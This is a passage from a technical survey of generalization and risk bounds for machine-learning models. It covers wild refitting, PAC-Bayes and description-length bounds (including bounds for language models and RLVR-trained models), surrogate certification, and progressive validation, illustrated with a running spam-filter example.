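A = max over f within 2r of h of (1/n)·Σ εᵢ·(h(xᵢ) − f\*(xᵢ))·(f(xᵢ) − h(xᵢ))

This is the same kind of maximum as W, with the model's error in place of the residuals. Wainwright argues that it should be smaller than the wild optimism whenever the pilot's error is smaller than the noise. In the four-measurement example, it is 3, compared with a wild optimism of 9, but it can be computed only if the true mean is known.

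The argument fails for a model that fits its training labels exactly. All its residuals are zero, so the new labels equal the old ones for every ρ and the wild optimism is zero. The pilot error then accounts for all of the optimism. Many modern networks fit their training data this closely, and for them the method needs a separate pilot that does not fit the labels exactly.

The theorems also require the following:

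- **A fixed design.** The result concerns fresh labels for the same inputs. For Nikolaou's memorize-and-smooth learner, the excess risk in 0-1 loss is about 10.5 points on fresh labels for the training inputs, but only 0.1 points on new inputs. A model can also do well on the old inputs and badly on new ones.
- **Independent, symmetric noise.** Spam labels break the symmetry. If 10% of emails like a given one are spam, the noise is 0.9 for one in ten of them and −0.1 for the rest. Wainwright notes that the bounds survive with a constant about twice as large.
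- **A non-expansive routine.** Suppose noise u in the labels moves the fit by d at each input. The average of d² must then be at most the average of u·d. This holds if the routine finds the closest point in a convex set, but training a neural network carries no such guarantee.
- **A hard constraint.** The theorems cover routines that search a limited set of models. They do not cover routines that add a penalty to the training error, which Wainwright leaves for future work.

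The routine must also accept labels that never occur in real data. If the filter gives a spam email a probability of 0.1, the residual is 0.9, so with ρ = 1 the new label is either 1.0 or −0.8.

In comparison, a bound computed from 2,000 held-out emails has no unknown terms and doesn't need the last three assumptions. But it bounds risk rather than excess risk, and the held-out emails could have improved the model if used for training.

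### Smoothing, motion capture and image denoising

Wainwright tested the method on problems with artificial noise, so that its estimates could be compared with the true excess risk. The first problem was to estimate a curve from noisy points using either total variation smoothing, which suits curves with steps, or Tikhonov smoothing, which suits gradual ones. As the true curve changed from stepped to smooth, the error of total variation smoothing rose and that of Tikhonov smoothing fell. The method's estimates with ρ between 1.0 and 1.4 followed both trends, so they could be used to choose between the two.

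The second problem was to recover a person's movement in three dimensions from flat images. The recording showed someone picking up an object, with 41 markers in 238 frames. It provided 19,516 observed coordinates for 29,274 unknown ones, so the method has to restrict how complex the movement can be. Wainwright tried nine limits between 200 and 900 on a measure of complexity. The reconstructed figure spun wildly with a limit of 900 and shrank with a limit of 200. The estimate with ρ = 1.2 was lowest at a limit of about 330, which gave a realistic movement. A sufficiently large ρ again gave an upper bound on the error.

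The third problem was removing noise from photographs with a method that relies on a pretrained neural network. Wainwright tried ρ = 1.0, 1.15 and 1.30.

| Image | Noise | ρ that gave an upper bound | Smoothing chosen with that ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sloth | Normal | 1.15 | As good as the best possible choice |
| Parrot | Heavy-tailed (Student-t) | 1.30 | Best of the three scales |
| Starfish | Much stronger in a central band | 1.30 | Best of the three scales, but short of the best possible |

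With ρ = 1.0, the estimates for the parrot were far too low and sometimes negative. In least squares, this happens because the fit absorbs some of the noise, which makes the residuals too small. With 100 examples, 20 features and a noise variance of 1, the fixed-design excess risk averages 0.20. The fit absorbs a fifth of the noise variance, so the wild optimism at ρ = 1 averages about 0.16 if all examples influence the fit equally. The bracket in the identity averages −0.20, so the estimate is −0.20 + 2 × 0.16 = 0.12. Setting ρ = 1.25 corrects it to 0.20. At ρ = 1, the average estimate is negative when the number of features exceeds half the number of examples.

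These scales are well below the value of 2 or more that the crossing rule gives for least squares. Wainwright could see which scale was large enough by comparing the estimates with the true error, but an ordinary user cannot. The estimates could be negative only because they kept the bracket, which contains the average squared noise. Not knowing the noise matters less when choosing between settings on the same data, since it adds the same amount to every estimate. The experiments therefore support using wild refitting for model selection more strongly than for guaranteed bounds. Of the three problems, only motion capture fits the conditions of the theorems, because the smoothing and denoising methods use penalties.

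### Other losses

Hu and Simchi-Levi (2025), in *Perturbing the Derivative*, extended the method to Bregman losses. These measure how far a convex function φ lies above its tangent line, and they include squared error and the Kullback–Leibler divergence. In place of adding noise to the fitted value, the team changes the slope of φ, choosing the new label so that

φ′(new label) = φ′(h(xᵢ)) − ρ·εᵢ·eᵢ

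For squared error, this amounts to the original method. The bound on excess risk includes the full training error, because the proof does not subtract the training error of f\*. With a noise variance of 1, the bound is therefore about 1 or more for the least-squares model whose excess risk is 0.002. Hu and Simchi-Levi, like Wainwright, did not rigorously bound the pilot error.

Hu and Simchi-Levi's second paper, *Perturbing the Derivative* (2025), addresses several of these gaps with doubly wild refitting. This version allows skewed noise and any convex loss whose curvature stays between two positive limits, α and β. It refits the model twice with the same coin tosses, pushing the labels in opposite directions, because skewed noise can affect the fit differently in each direction. The bound multiplies the sum of the two wild optimisms by β/α. It also includes the empirical excess risk rather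 than the whole training error, and we can again drop the empirical excess risk if the class contains f\*.

The drawback is a larger allowance for luck. In the least-squares example with 20 features, this term is 0.10 at 95% confidence, 50 times the excess risk, even if r is known exactly. Hu and Simchi-Levi also prove that the pilot error is at most a constant times the wild optimism if the class is rich enough, the sample is large and the pilot is close to f\*. But the theorem does not specify the constant, and the team does not know how close its pilot is. A further theorem bounds ‖h − h₀‖ without the non-expansive condition, but it assumes that the class contains f\*. The theory also assumes a convex class, but the average of two neural networks of the same size is generally not a network of that size. Neither paper reports experiments.

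### Refitting on small subsamples

Retraining a large model even once may take too much compute. In *Interleaved Resampling and Refitting*, Hu and Simchi-Levi (2026) train the original model on all n examples but refit only on small random subsets of n^β examples, with β below 1. In each of K rounds, they draw a new subset and refit twice, once in each direction, and the bound uses the average over rounds. With n = 10,000 and β = 0.6, each subset has 251 examples. The 20 refits in ten rounds then process about 5,000 examples in total, half as many as one full refit.

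This is also the first version with a guarantee for new inputs. To extend the bound from the old inputs to new ones, Hu and Simchi-Levi assume that the inputs have a density on a cube that stays between two positive limits, that the noise has a known maximum, that the functions in the class do not vary too much at fine scales, and that the class contains f\*. The bound for new inputs is at least four times the bound for the old inputs, and more if the density is uneven.

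The numerical guarantee is very weak. One remainder term shrinks only with the number of rounds, and more data does not reduce it directly:

32·r·τ·√( ln(K/δ) / K )

where τ is the maximum noise. In the least-squares example with τ = 4 and K = 30, this is about 3 at 95% confidence. Getting it down to the excess risk of 0.002 would take about 190 million rounds. The main term is also large, because a model fits noise more easily on 251 examples than on 10,000. If the team sets ρ as the theorem requires, the two wild optimisms add up to about 0.15, some 76 times the excess risk.

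Hu and Simchi-Levi tested the method on four artificial regression problems, which they ran on a laptop.

| Model | Training examples | Examples per refit | Rounds | Noise scales tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network with two hidden layers | 500 to 4,000 | 41 to 144 | 30 | 0.1 to 5.0 |
| Random forest | 1,000 to 20,000 | 31 to 141 | 20 | 0.05 to 0.4 |
| Five-layer Transformer | 2,000 to 8,000 | 95 to 219 | 10 | 0.4 to 0.9 |
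| Seven-layer network, heavy-tailed noise | 2,000 to 8,000 | 95 to 219 | 10 | 0.05 to 1.0 |

Hu and Simchi-Levi report that the wild optimism closely tracked the true excess risk when ρ was well chosen. This is weak evidence that the bound is tight, because the plotted values leave out the remainder terms and the pilot error. The result also depends heavily on ρ. For least squares, the wild optimism is proportional to ρ, so some value of ρ always makes it equal to the true excess risk. In the example with 20 features, that value is about 0.013, while the theorem requires 0.95. They acknowledge that users have to pick ρ by hand, and that an automatic rule would make the method much more practical.

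They present the method as a way to evaluate large language models, but their Transformer took five numbers as input and had a hidden width of 32. Among the models in these tests, the pretrained denoising network in Wainwright's experiments is the closest to one in real use, but the refits there reran the denoising of a single image without retraining the network.

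## PAC-Bayes and compression bounds

The union bound gave each of N models an equal share, δ/N, of the tolerated failure probability. The team can instead give larger shares to the models it expects training to return, as long as it sets the shares before seeing the data and they add up to at most δ. A model with a larger share gets a smaller margin, and all 10,000 emails remain available for training.

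### Paying for description length

Suppose the team has a code that writes each model as a string of bits, and no model's string is the beginning of another's. Now generate bits by tossing a fair coin. The tosses begin with a given string of L bits with probability 2^(−L). They can begin with at most one model's string, so these probabilities add up to at most 1. The team can therefore give a model with a description length of L bits the share δ·2^(−L). Putting this share into the one-sided Hoeffding bound gives, with probability at least 1 − δ and for all models at once,

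R(h) ≤ Rₙ(h) + √( (L·ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) )

The same step in the Chernoff bound gives the tighter Occam's razor bound:

kl(Rₙ(h), R(h)) ≤ (L·ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n

Guan, Farokhi and Zhu (2025), in *A DPI-PAC-Bayesian Framework for Generalization Bounds*, call this the tightest training-set bound and cite Langford's proof that nobody can improve it without further information. The table shows both bounds for 10,000 emails, a training error of 3% and δ = 0.05.

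| Description length | Hoeffding margin | Hoeffding bound | Occam's razor bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 2.2 points | 5.2% | 3.8% |
| 100 bits | 6.0 points | 9.0% | 5.5% |
| 1,000 bits | 18.7 points | 21.7% | 13.9% |
| 10,000 bits | 58.9 points | 61.9% | 56.7% |
| 32 million bits | 3,330 points | vacuous | vacuous |

The last row is for a network with a million 32-bit parameters. The Hoeffding margin already reaches 100 percentage points at about 29,000 bits, or 900 parameters. To match the 5.9% bound that the team got from 2,000 held-out emails, a classifier with a 3% training error would need a description of at most about 130 bits, roughly four 32-bit numbers. The compression bound, like the held-out bound, is an upper bound on R(h), so the team can use it in the formula for excess risk over the best model in the class.

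No code can give every model a short description, since at most 2^100 models can have 100-bit descriptions. A model that memorizes 10,000 coin-toss labels typically needs about 10,000 bits, because there are too few shorter strings to cover most of the possible labellings. For a 10,000-bit model that makes no training mistakes, the Occam's razor bound is 50%, which equals the risk of any classifier on such labels.

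A model's description can also be a list of training examples. Some algorithms, such as the support vector machine, would return the same model if trained on only a few of their training examples. The team can then describe the model by listing these examples, and count its mistakes on the rest. Picking 100 emails out of 10,000 takes about 800 bits. The margin is then about 17 points under the version of this sample-compression bound used in *Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026).

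### From one model to a distribution

PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") replace the single model with a probability distribution over models. The team chooses a prior distribution P before seeing the data, and training turns it into a posterior distribution Q. The prior doesn't have to express a true belief, because the bound is valid for any P that does not depend on the data. A poor choice only makes it looser. The price is the Kullback–Leibler divergence

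KL(Q‖P) = average over models h drawn from Q of ln( Q(h)/P(h) )

If Q puts all its weight on one model with P(h) = 2^(−L), the complexity term KL(Q‖P) is L·ln 2, the same as before. Spreading Q over many such models makes the term smaller. Suppose 2^900 models with 1,000-bit descriptions all do about equally well on the training emails, and Q picks among them evenly. The term then falls to the equivalent of 100 bits, and the Hoeffding-style margin falls from about 19 points to 6. PAC-Bayes therefore gives tighter bounds for models whose performance holds up under small changes to their weights.

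With probability at least 1 − δ, every posterior Q satisfies

kl(average training error, average risk) ≤ ( KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ) ) / n

where both averages are over models drawn from Q. Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues (2021), in *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?*, credit Germain and colleagues (2009) with a general form of this theorem that allows other ways of measuring the gap. The proof has four steps:

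1. For one model fixed in advance, the average of exp(n·kl(Rₙ(h), R(h))) over datasets is at most 2√n.
2. Since P does not depend on the data, the same limit applies after averaging over models drawn from P. By Markov's inequality, this average over models is at most 2√n/δ with probability at least 1 − δ.
3. The average of any quantity X under Q is at most KL(Q‖P) plus the logarithm of the average of e^X under P. Setting X = n·kl(Rₙ(h), R(h)) carries the limit over from P to Q.
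4. Because kl is convex, its value at the two averages is at most its average value.

The bound applies to a randomized predictor that draws a new model from Q for each email, not to the single model at the centre of Q. The risk of a majority vote over Q is at most twice the average risk of models drawn from Q.

For linear classifiers, *A Comparison of Tight Generalization Error Bounds* (Kääriäinen and Langford, 2005) uses a standard normal prior on the weights and shifts it by a distance μ in the direction that training found. The KL divergence between the shifted distribution and the prior is μ²/2, however many features there are. A larger μ makes classifiers drawn from the shifted distribution behave more like the trained one, but it also increases the KL divergence. With μ = 10 and an average training error of 3% on 10,000 emails, the bound on the average risk is 5.2%. This is lower than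 the held-out bound of 5.9%, but it applies to the randomly drawn classifiers, which usually make more mistakes than the trained one.

### Priors learned from part of the data

A prior chosen without information about the task is usually far from the posterior. The team can get a closer prior by training it on some of the emails and computing the bound on the others. The posterior may still use all the emails. For instance, the team could fit the prior P on 8,000 emails, adjust it to the posterior Q using all 10,000, and compute the bound's average error term on the 2,000 that were not used to fit P.

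Critics can object that this is held-out evaluation in another form. If the posterior equals the prior, the KL divergence is zero and the 2,000 emails are a test set. The bound is then worse than an ordinary test-set bound because of the extra ln(2√n) term. For an error rate of 5%, it is 7.1%, compared with 6.3% from the Chernoff bound and 5.9% from the exact binomial bound. Moving the posterior away from the prior offsets this disadvantage only if it removes enough mistakes. With a KL divergence of 5, the posterior would have to lower the average number of mistakes on these emails from 100 to about 69 to match the exact binomial bound of 5.9%.

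Experiments by Bazinet and colleagues support the objection. They trained a network on 60% or 70% of their CIFAR-10 training images, added noise to its weights to form a prior, and then learned a posterior. The KL divergence between posterior and prior was only 1.6 nats, or about 2 bits. On MNIST, with 20% of the data used for the first stage, it was 4.7 nats. When they instead described the second stage's changes in bits, the tightest CIFAR-10 bounds came from models that had improved little or not at all since the first stage. In these cases, nearly all the learning took place in the first stage, on data not used to compute the bound.

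The argument for PAC-Bayes bounds is that the posterior can learn from every example, whereas an ordinary test set requires keeping some examples out of training. This matters when examples are scarce.

### Bounds for language models

In 2017, Dziugaite and Roy obtained non-vacuous PAC-Bayes bounds for randomized neural networks with many more parameters than training examples, by searching for a posterior with a low bound. Than and Phan (2025), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, credit Lotfi and colleagues (2024) with extending non-vacuous bounds to language models such as GPT-2 and LLaMA 2. Lotfi and colleagues combined compression, quantization (rounding the weights to a few values) and fine-tuning, so their bounds apply to the compressed versions of the models.

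A team can also keep the weights fixed and search for a good prompt, the instruction text given to a language model. The prior is then the probability the model assigns to the prompt, so natural phrases take few bits to encode. Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, tried this with Gemini 2.0 Flash on labelling online comments as hate speech. Searching for the lowest bound produced "Is this hate speech?", which takes about 25 bits if the prior is conditioned on a short description of the task. Searching for the highest training accuracy produced a long definition that takes about 120 bits.

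| Prompt | Training error | Test error | 90% bound at 160 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Is this hate speech?" | 13.1% | 11.2% | 46.8% |
| Long definition | 8.7% | 14.1% | 95.3% |

Using the penalty led to the better prompt here, although one comparison on one dataset is little evidence. The 46.8% bound is a weak guarantee. The Occam's razor bound would give about 35% from the same figures. If the team instead chose a prompt using 80 examples and tested it on the other 80, 11 test mistakes would give an exact bound of about 20%.

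### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studied a common way of training language models on tasks whose answers a program can check. The model generates answers, and training makes the correct ones more probable. They started from Qwen3.5-4B, a model with about four billion parameters. Since the code can treat the starting model as known, a description only has to cover the changes to it. They kept these changes short in three stages:

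1. They trained a "teacher" by reinforcement learning, using an ordinary set of added weights.
2. They trained a "student" to imitate the teacher's probabilities for each next token (a word or part of one) on text that the student itself had generated. The student could change the starting model only through a small set of numbers that multiply fixed random matrices.
3. They rounded each of these numbers to one of five values, which takes 2.3 bits per number.

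The bound depends only on the student's description and its performance on the training tasks, so the teacher can be arbitrarily complex. Using a teacher raised the bounds on accuracy by 15% on average compared with training the small set of numbers by reinforcement learning.

Language models also sample their answers at random, which the basic derivation does not allow for. Zhu and colleagues therefore add independent random noise to each token's score and choose the token with the highest total. With the right kind of noise, this selects each token with the probability the model assigns to it. The answer is then a fixed function of the prompt, the noise and the model. One margin covers the choice of prompts and another covers the noise. The margin for the noise shrinks as the model answers each prompt more times.

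They used between 438,908 and 2,544,390 training tasks in each of four areas: maths, programming, general knowledge and writing database queries. At 95% confidence, the lower bounds on accuracy were 6 to 11 points below the students' measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the starting model's. The students kept 84% to 97% of their teachers' accuracy.

These are strong results for a training-set bound, but they depend on very large datasets. In the three smaller areas, the penalty for description length was 7 to 8 points. With 456,285 maths problems, a penalty of 7.5 points corresponds to a description of about 7,400 bits. With 10,000 examples, the penalty for the same description would be 51 points.

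A held-out set would also have given a better bound. Zhu and colleagues prove that the description-length penalty disappears if the model is independent of the labelled tasks used for the bound. Their theorem is meant for tasks from a different distribution, but it applies equally to the original one. Holding out 4,096 maths problems, less than 1% of the total, and generating 64 answers to each would leave a margin of 2.4 points. The same margin would apply to the teacher, so the team would lose no accuracy to compression.

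Any such application relies on two assumptions that should be checked. The first is that the starting model did not learn from the training tasks, which came from public datasets that its developers may have used. A held-out set from the same sources would have the same problem. The second is that the tasks are independent, but the 2.5 million database queries are grouped by database, with about 153 queries for each of 16,583 databases. If we count each database as one observation, a 7,400-bit description adds about 39 percentage points to the bound instead of 3.

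### A claimed bound for unmodified ImageNet models

Compression changes the model, so the resulting bound gives little information about the original. Than and Phan claim that their bound avoids this problem. They computed it for 30 image classifiers exactly as published, some with over 600 million parameters. They divide the inputs into 200 regions and count how many training images fall into each. The bound is the training error plus a term based on these counts. For one Vision Transformer with a test error of 20.3%, the bound is 30.0% at 95% confidence.

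The added term does not depend on the classifier. It is 36.7, 32.0 or 26.5 percentage points, depending on the choice of regions. The bound therefore ranks models only by training error, and it would certify a network that has memorized noise. Zhang and colleagues' network reached a training error of 4.8% on the same ImageNet images with random labels. The formula would give an upper bound of 31% to 42% on its risk, but no classifier can have a risk below 99.9% when the labels are random choices among 1,000 classes.

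The bound cannot be valid for trained models in general. Its proof fixes the trained model and then treats the training examples as independent draws from the distribution, but training chose the model to fit those examples, so they are not independent draws given the model. This step is valid for a model chosen without using the examples, and for such a model the exact binomial bound is far tighter. With the 50,000 labelled validation images, the binomial bound is 20.6% for the same Vision Transformer.

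### Certifying a network through a simpler one

One can bound an unmodified network's risk by finding a second model with a good risk bound and adding a bound on how often the two models disagree, as in withhold and gap. Kääriäinen and Langford used this method in 2005 to turn bounds on randomized classifiers into bounds on a single final classifier.

Bazinet and colleagues applied it to an MNIST network with a test error of 0.50% and a CIFAR-10 network with a test error of 5.84%. They tried several kinds of simpler model, or surrogate, and the table shows the resulting 99% bounds on the original networks. The last row is a calculation of the exact test-set bound if the roughly 10,000 images used to measure disagreement had kept their labels.

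| How the surrogate gets its bound | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on a random subset, tested on the rest | 1.8% | 17.4% |
| Model compression | 3.5% | 35.1% |
| PAC-Bayes | 4.8% | 28.1% |
| Sample compression (Pick-To-Learn) | 3.9% | 57.1% |
| No surrogate, labelled test images | about 0.7% | about 6.4% |

On both datasets, the best surrogate's own bound came from a test set. Most of the remaining looseness on CIFAR-10 comes from counting every disagreement with the surrogate as a mistake by the network. Surrogates make sense when labels are expensive and unlabelled examples are plentiful, or when the network has already trained on every labelled example.

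The disagreement rate is more useful on its own when a team replaces one model with another. Bazinet and colleagues took two language models that classify product reviews and reduced their weights to 4 bits each. Using the better of two methods for each model, they showed that the reduction raised the risk by at most about 2 points, although both versions of each model were too large for a useful bound on the risk itself.

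### Comparisons on equal data

PAC-Bayes should help most on tiny datasets, where holding out examples does the most harm to training. Foong and colleagues tested this on artificial classification problems with one input feature and either 30 or 60 examples. To make each bound as tight as they could, they trained neural networks on 80,000 such problems to choose the classifier, the prior and, for some bounds, the form of the bound. They then averaged the 90% bounds over 1,024 new problems.

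PAC-Bayes bounds with a prior learned on 40% of the data were slightly tighter than any Chernoff test-set bound. The exact binomial test-set bound was the tightest overall, using 40% of the data for training and 60% for testing. But the classifier trained for that bound had about twice the actual risk of the PAC-Bayes classifier that learned its prior from the same share of the data. The test-set bound is therefore the better choice here only for a team that needs the lowest certified risk rather than the best classifier.

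The exact bound is hard to beat because it uses the full binomial distribution, while every PAC-Bayes bound in this family discards some of that information. Foong and colleagues proved that none of them can be tighter on average than the formula above with its ln(2√n) term removed. When the posterior equals the prior, that idealized formula is the Chernoff test-set bound, which is looser than the exact one. Nobody has yet proved that the idealized formula is a valid bound for every problem. Guan and colleagues remove the ln(2√n) term for a finite class with a uniform prior and a single returned model, where their result matches the Occam's razor bound.

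These losses matter most in small samples. For one mistake on 18 test examples at 90% confidence, the exact bound is 20%, the Chernoff bound is 24% and the PAC-Bayes bound with a KL divergence of zero is 35%. Better learning would have to lower the PAC-Bayes bound by 15 percentage points for it to match the exact bound. Foong and colleagues also cite a comparison by Langford on real datasets of about 145 examples, in which test-set bounds did better.

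Kääriäinen and Langford compared a wider range of methods on public datasets, using decision trees and support vector machines. Their baseline was the exact test-set bound. The alternatives included the PAC-Bayes bound for linear classifiers, cross-validation, testing each model on the next examples before training on them, and bagging. Bagging trains each classifier on a random sample drawn with replacement, which leaves about 37% of the examples for testing.

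To compare the resampling methods on 10,000 emails, suppose all the classifiers have a test error of 5%, and the team reserves half of δ = 0.05 for their disagreement with a final classifier trained on all the emails.

| Method | Test emails per classifier | Bound before adding disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| One test set of 10% | 1,000 | 6.5% |
| Ten-fold cross-validation | 1,000 | 7.3% |
| Bagging, ten classifiers | about 3,680 | 6.1% |
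| One test set of 37% | 3,680 | 5.8% |

As with five folds, cross-validation gives a looser bound than a single test set of the same size, because the team has to divide δ among the classifiers. Bagging tightens the bound only because its test sets are larger, and a single test set of that size gives an even tighter one.

### Combining a training-set bound with a test-set bound

The team can use both kinds of bound. It can train on 8,000 emails, compute one bound from the training error and another from the 2,000 held-out emails, each at 97.5% confidence, and report the lower one. The reported bound is valid at 95% confidence by the union bound. If the training-set bound is useless, the team reports 6.05% instead of 5.9%. But this method can never improve on the better of the two bounds.

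Langford (2002), in *Combining Train Set and Test Set Bounds*, proposed a method that can. For each candidate risk p, the team computes two numbers:

- the probability of making 100 or fewer mistakes on the held-out emails if the risk is p
- the smallest δ at which the training-set bound would rule out p, capped at 1.

Each number is small when the data are evidence against p. The team multiplies the two numbers and rejects p if the product is at most a threshold t. If p is the true risk, each number falls below any level u with probability at most u, even given the other number. The product is then at most t with probability at most t·(1 − ln t). Setting this bound to 0.05 gives t = 0.0087.

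Suppose the classifier has a training error of 3% on the 8,000 emails. If its description takes 1,000 bits, the training-set bound rules out none of the relevant values of p, and the combined bound is 6.3%. If it takes 100 bits, each bound alone is 5.88% and the combined bound is 5.85%. The gain is small because the training error's evidence against p rises steeply, from none at p = 5.8% to enough to reject p by itself at p = 5.88%.

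Two test sets would combine much better, because the evidence from each builds up gradually. Langford tried the method on decision trees for 13 public datasets and reports that the combined bound was never much worse than the better of the two bounds it combines, and was sometimes tighter than both.

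## Testing each model on the next example before training on it

A held-out email can serve for both testing and training if the test comes first. Blum and colleagues introduced this method, called progressive validation, alongside their k-fold results. The team trains a classifier on 8,000 emails, tests it on the next one, then adds that email to the training set and updates the classifier. After doing this for all 2,000 remaining emails, the team reports the share of mistakes. Each email tests a slightly different classifier, and these 2,000 classifiers were trained on about 9,000 emails on average instead of 8,000.

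The method suits learners that need little computation to update after each example. A learner that must retrain from scratch each time would need 2,000 training runs, so Kääriäinen and Langford suggest updating it only after each batch of test examples.

### Why the tests are fair

Let hᵢ be the classifier tested on email i, and let Lᵢ be its loss on that email. The past, meaning all the data and random numbers used before email i, determines hᵢ, while email i is a fresh draw. Given the past, the expected value of Lᵢ (the conditional risk) is therefore R(hᵢ), and the difference Dᵢ = R(hᵢ) − Lᵢ has mean zero. The differences Dᵢ form a martingale difference sequence. A gambler's winnings on each round of a fair game are another example, even if the gambler sets each stake after seeing the earlier results.

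The differences are not independent, because a mistake on one email changes the later classifiers. But Hoeffding's inequality only needs each difference to average zero given the past. For m test emails, the proof has four steps:

1. Given the past, Dᵢ has mean zero and lies in an interval of length 1. For any λ > 0, the average of exp(λDᵢ) is then at most exp(λ²/8).
2. The quantity exp(λ(D₁ + … + Dₘ)) is a product of m factors. Given everything before the last email, all factors except the last are fixed numbers, and the last averages at most exp(λ²/8). Removing the factors one at a time from the end shows that the whole product averages at most exp(mλ²/8).
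3. By Markov's inequality, the sum of the differences reaches mε with probability at most exp(mλ²/8 − λmε).
4. Setting λ = 4ε makes this exp(−2mε²).

So with probability at least 1 − δ,

average of R(hᵢ) ≤ average of Lᵢ + √( ln(1/δ) / (2m) )

The margin for 2,000 emails is 2.7 points, the same as for one classifier and an ordinary held-out set. Blum and colleagues also compared the progressive estimate with a test on m new emails in which a randomly chosen hᵢ labels each one. They proved that the progressive estimate's variance is no larger than that test's, but their argument does not extend to higher moments.

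The proof fails if a loss involves more than one example. Suppose the team wants a filter that ranks spam above other mail, and counts the pairs it puts in the wrong order. If it pairs each new email with all the earlier ones, one email in every pair has already helped train the filter, so the expected loss given the past is no longer the risk. Wang, Khardon and colleagues (2013), in *Online Learning with Pairwise Loss Functions*, repaired the proof by covering the class of models with a finite net. At n = 10,000 and 95% confidence, their margin for the average risk is at least 29 points, even if the net contains a single model. Using each email in only one pair restores the simple proof but makes less use of the data.

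### Comparison with a held-out set

Blum and colleagues tried the method on an artificial task with 1,000 true-or-false features, one of which always equals the label. The learner discards every feature that has disagreed with a label and takes a majority vote of the rest. Each example eliminates about half of the remaining wrong features, so the learner does little better than guessing at first and improves sharply at around ten examples.

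With five training examples and ten test examples, progressive validation produced a much better classifier and a more accurate error estimate than an ordinary held-out test. Low error rates are easier to estimate, so a second held-out test used nine training examples to produce a classifier of similar quality. Progressive validation with 15 examples in total still produced a better classifier and a more accurate estimate than this held-out test with 19.

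The design of the task implies a risk of about 43% after five examples and 24% after nine, and an average of 21% for the ten classifiers in the progressive test. Few real learners improve this abruptly, so the experiment shows how much the method can gain in a favourable case.

On real data, the gain was small. Kääriäinen and Langford compared 99% bounds for 29 combinations of dataset and learning algorithm, using a tenth of the labelled data for testing and ten updates during the test. An ordinary binomial bound does not cover classifiers that change in response to earlier results. They therefore computed the worst case over all learners, by imagining an adversary that picks each classifier's risk after seeing the earlier results. If gₙ(x) is the highest probability with which the adversary can make the total risk exceed the number of mistakes by x or more in n tests, then

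gₙ(x) = max over p of [ p·gₙ₋₁(x + 1 − p) + (1 − p)·gₙ₋₁(x − p) ]

A mistake, which has probability p, moves the adversary 1 − p further from its target, and a correct label moves it p closer. A refined version that also tracks the number of mistakes is only somewhat looser than the binomial bound, but it takes a lot of computation. For very large datasets, they used a looser formula instead.

| Task | Held-out test: error | Held-out test: bound | Progressive: error | Progressive: bound |
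|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter recognition, decision tree | 12.5% | 14.3% | 11.8% | 13.2% |
| Digit 0 or another digit, 10,000 examples | 0.57% | 1.21% | 0.58% | 1.16% |
| Credit approval, decision tree | 10.1% | 25.4% | 11.5% | 29.3% |
| All ten digits, full MNIST | 1.72% | 2.09% | 1.70% | 4.34% |

Progressive validation gave a lower error in 13 of the 29 cases and a higher error in 10, but it gave a tighter bound in only four.

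### The average model and the last one

The bound covers the average risk of the classifiers tested, but the team would probably prefer to deploy the last one. In the artificial task, the classifier trained on all 15 examples has a risk below 1%, compared with the 21% average. The last classifier can also be much worse than the average. If the final update ruins the spam filter, no test in the sequence will detect it.

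The team can bound the last classifier's risk by taking the risk bound for a randomly chosen earlier classifier and adding the rate at which the two disagree on unlabelled emails. Kääriäinen and Langford did this, and their bound was tighter than the equivalent held-out test bound in 10 of the 29 cases.

### Confidence over whole runs

The 95% confidence level applies to the whole run, before anyone sees the data. Suppose a classifier labels every email by a coin toss and never changes, so its risk is 50%. If it makes no mistakes in five tests, the exact 95% upper bound is 45%, which is below the true risk. This happens in one run out of 32, or 3.1%, which is within the permitted 5%. But if the first four labels are right, the probability that the run ends with a false bound is 50%, and after a fifth correct label it is 100%.

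Commenters on the blog post *The State of Tight Bounds* discuss this problem through an objection by the statistician Radford Neal to bounds based on training error. Even if training error and risk differ by more than ε with probability below δ, that probability may not be below δ once the training error has turned out to be 2%. One commenter imagines an insurance company that charges a premium of δ and pays $1 if a client's model does worse than its bound. Clients would train simple models on large datasets, buy insurance only if they got lucky, and bankrupt the company. A reply describes a company that avoids bankruptcy by selling each policy before the client draws the training examples.

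Suppose 1,000 owners of coin-toss classifiers each pay 5 cents before their five tests. The company collects $50 and pays out about $31. If the owners can see their results before deciding whether to buy, only the 31 or so whose classifiers made no mistakes will buy. The company then collects about $1.56 and still pays out about $31.

The post's author accepted that people misread bounds in this way, and argued that no guarantee can be both conditional on the observed data and nearly free of assumptions, as they want. Bounds can still help a manager check employees' models, because over many projects they will rarely be wrong. This only works if the manager sees the bound from every project, including those with disappointing results.

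### Variance terms

Hoeffding's margin ignores the fact that a low error rate makes the losses less variable. In an ordinary test, Bernstein's inequality uses this variance. In progressive validation, the variance of the next loss depends on the current classifier and is therefore itself random. Freedman's inequality allows for this. If S is the sum of the differences Dᵢ and V is the sum of their variances, each given its own past, then

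P(S ≥ s and V ≤ v) ≤ exp( −s² / (2v + 2s/3) )

Any variance or weight attached to a test must be predictable, meaning that it depends only on what was observed before the test. Suppose the team drops every difference Dᵢ from a test that the classifier got wrong. With a risk of 5%, the remaining differences are all 0.05, so their sum grows steadily instead of staying near zero.

The team does not know V, because it depends on the unknown risks. Cesa-Bianchi and Gentile, in *Improved Risk Tail Bounds for On-Line Algorithms*, use the fact that the variance of a loss between 0 and 1 is at most its mean. They then apply Freedman's inequality separately for each range of V and add up the failure probabilities. If q is the average progressive loss over n examples, the average risk is at most

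q + 2·√( (q/n)·ln((nq + 3)/δ) ) + (36/n)·ln((nq + 3)/δ)

If the number of mistakes stays constant as n grows, this bound shrinks at the fast rate of 1/n. But for 100 mistakes in 2,000 emails, it is 21.5%, while Hoeffding's inequality gives 7.7%. Even with no mistakes, it is tighter than Hoeffding's bound only above about 14,500 examples.

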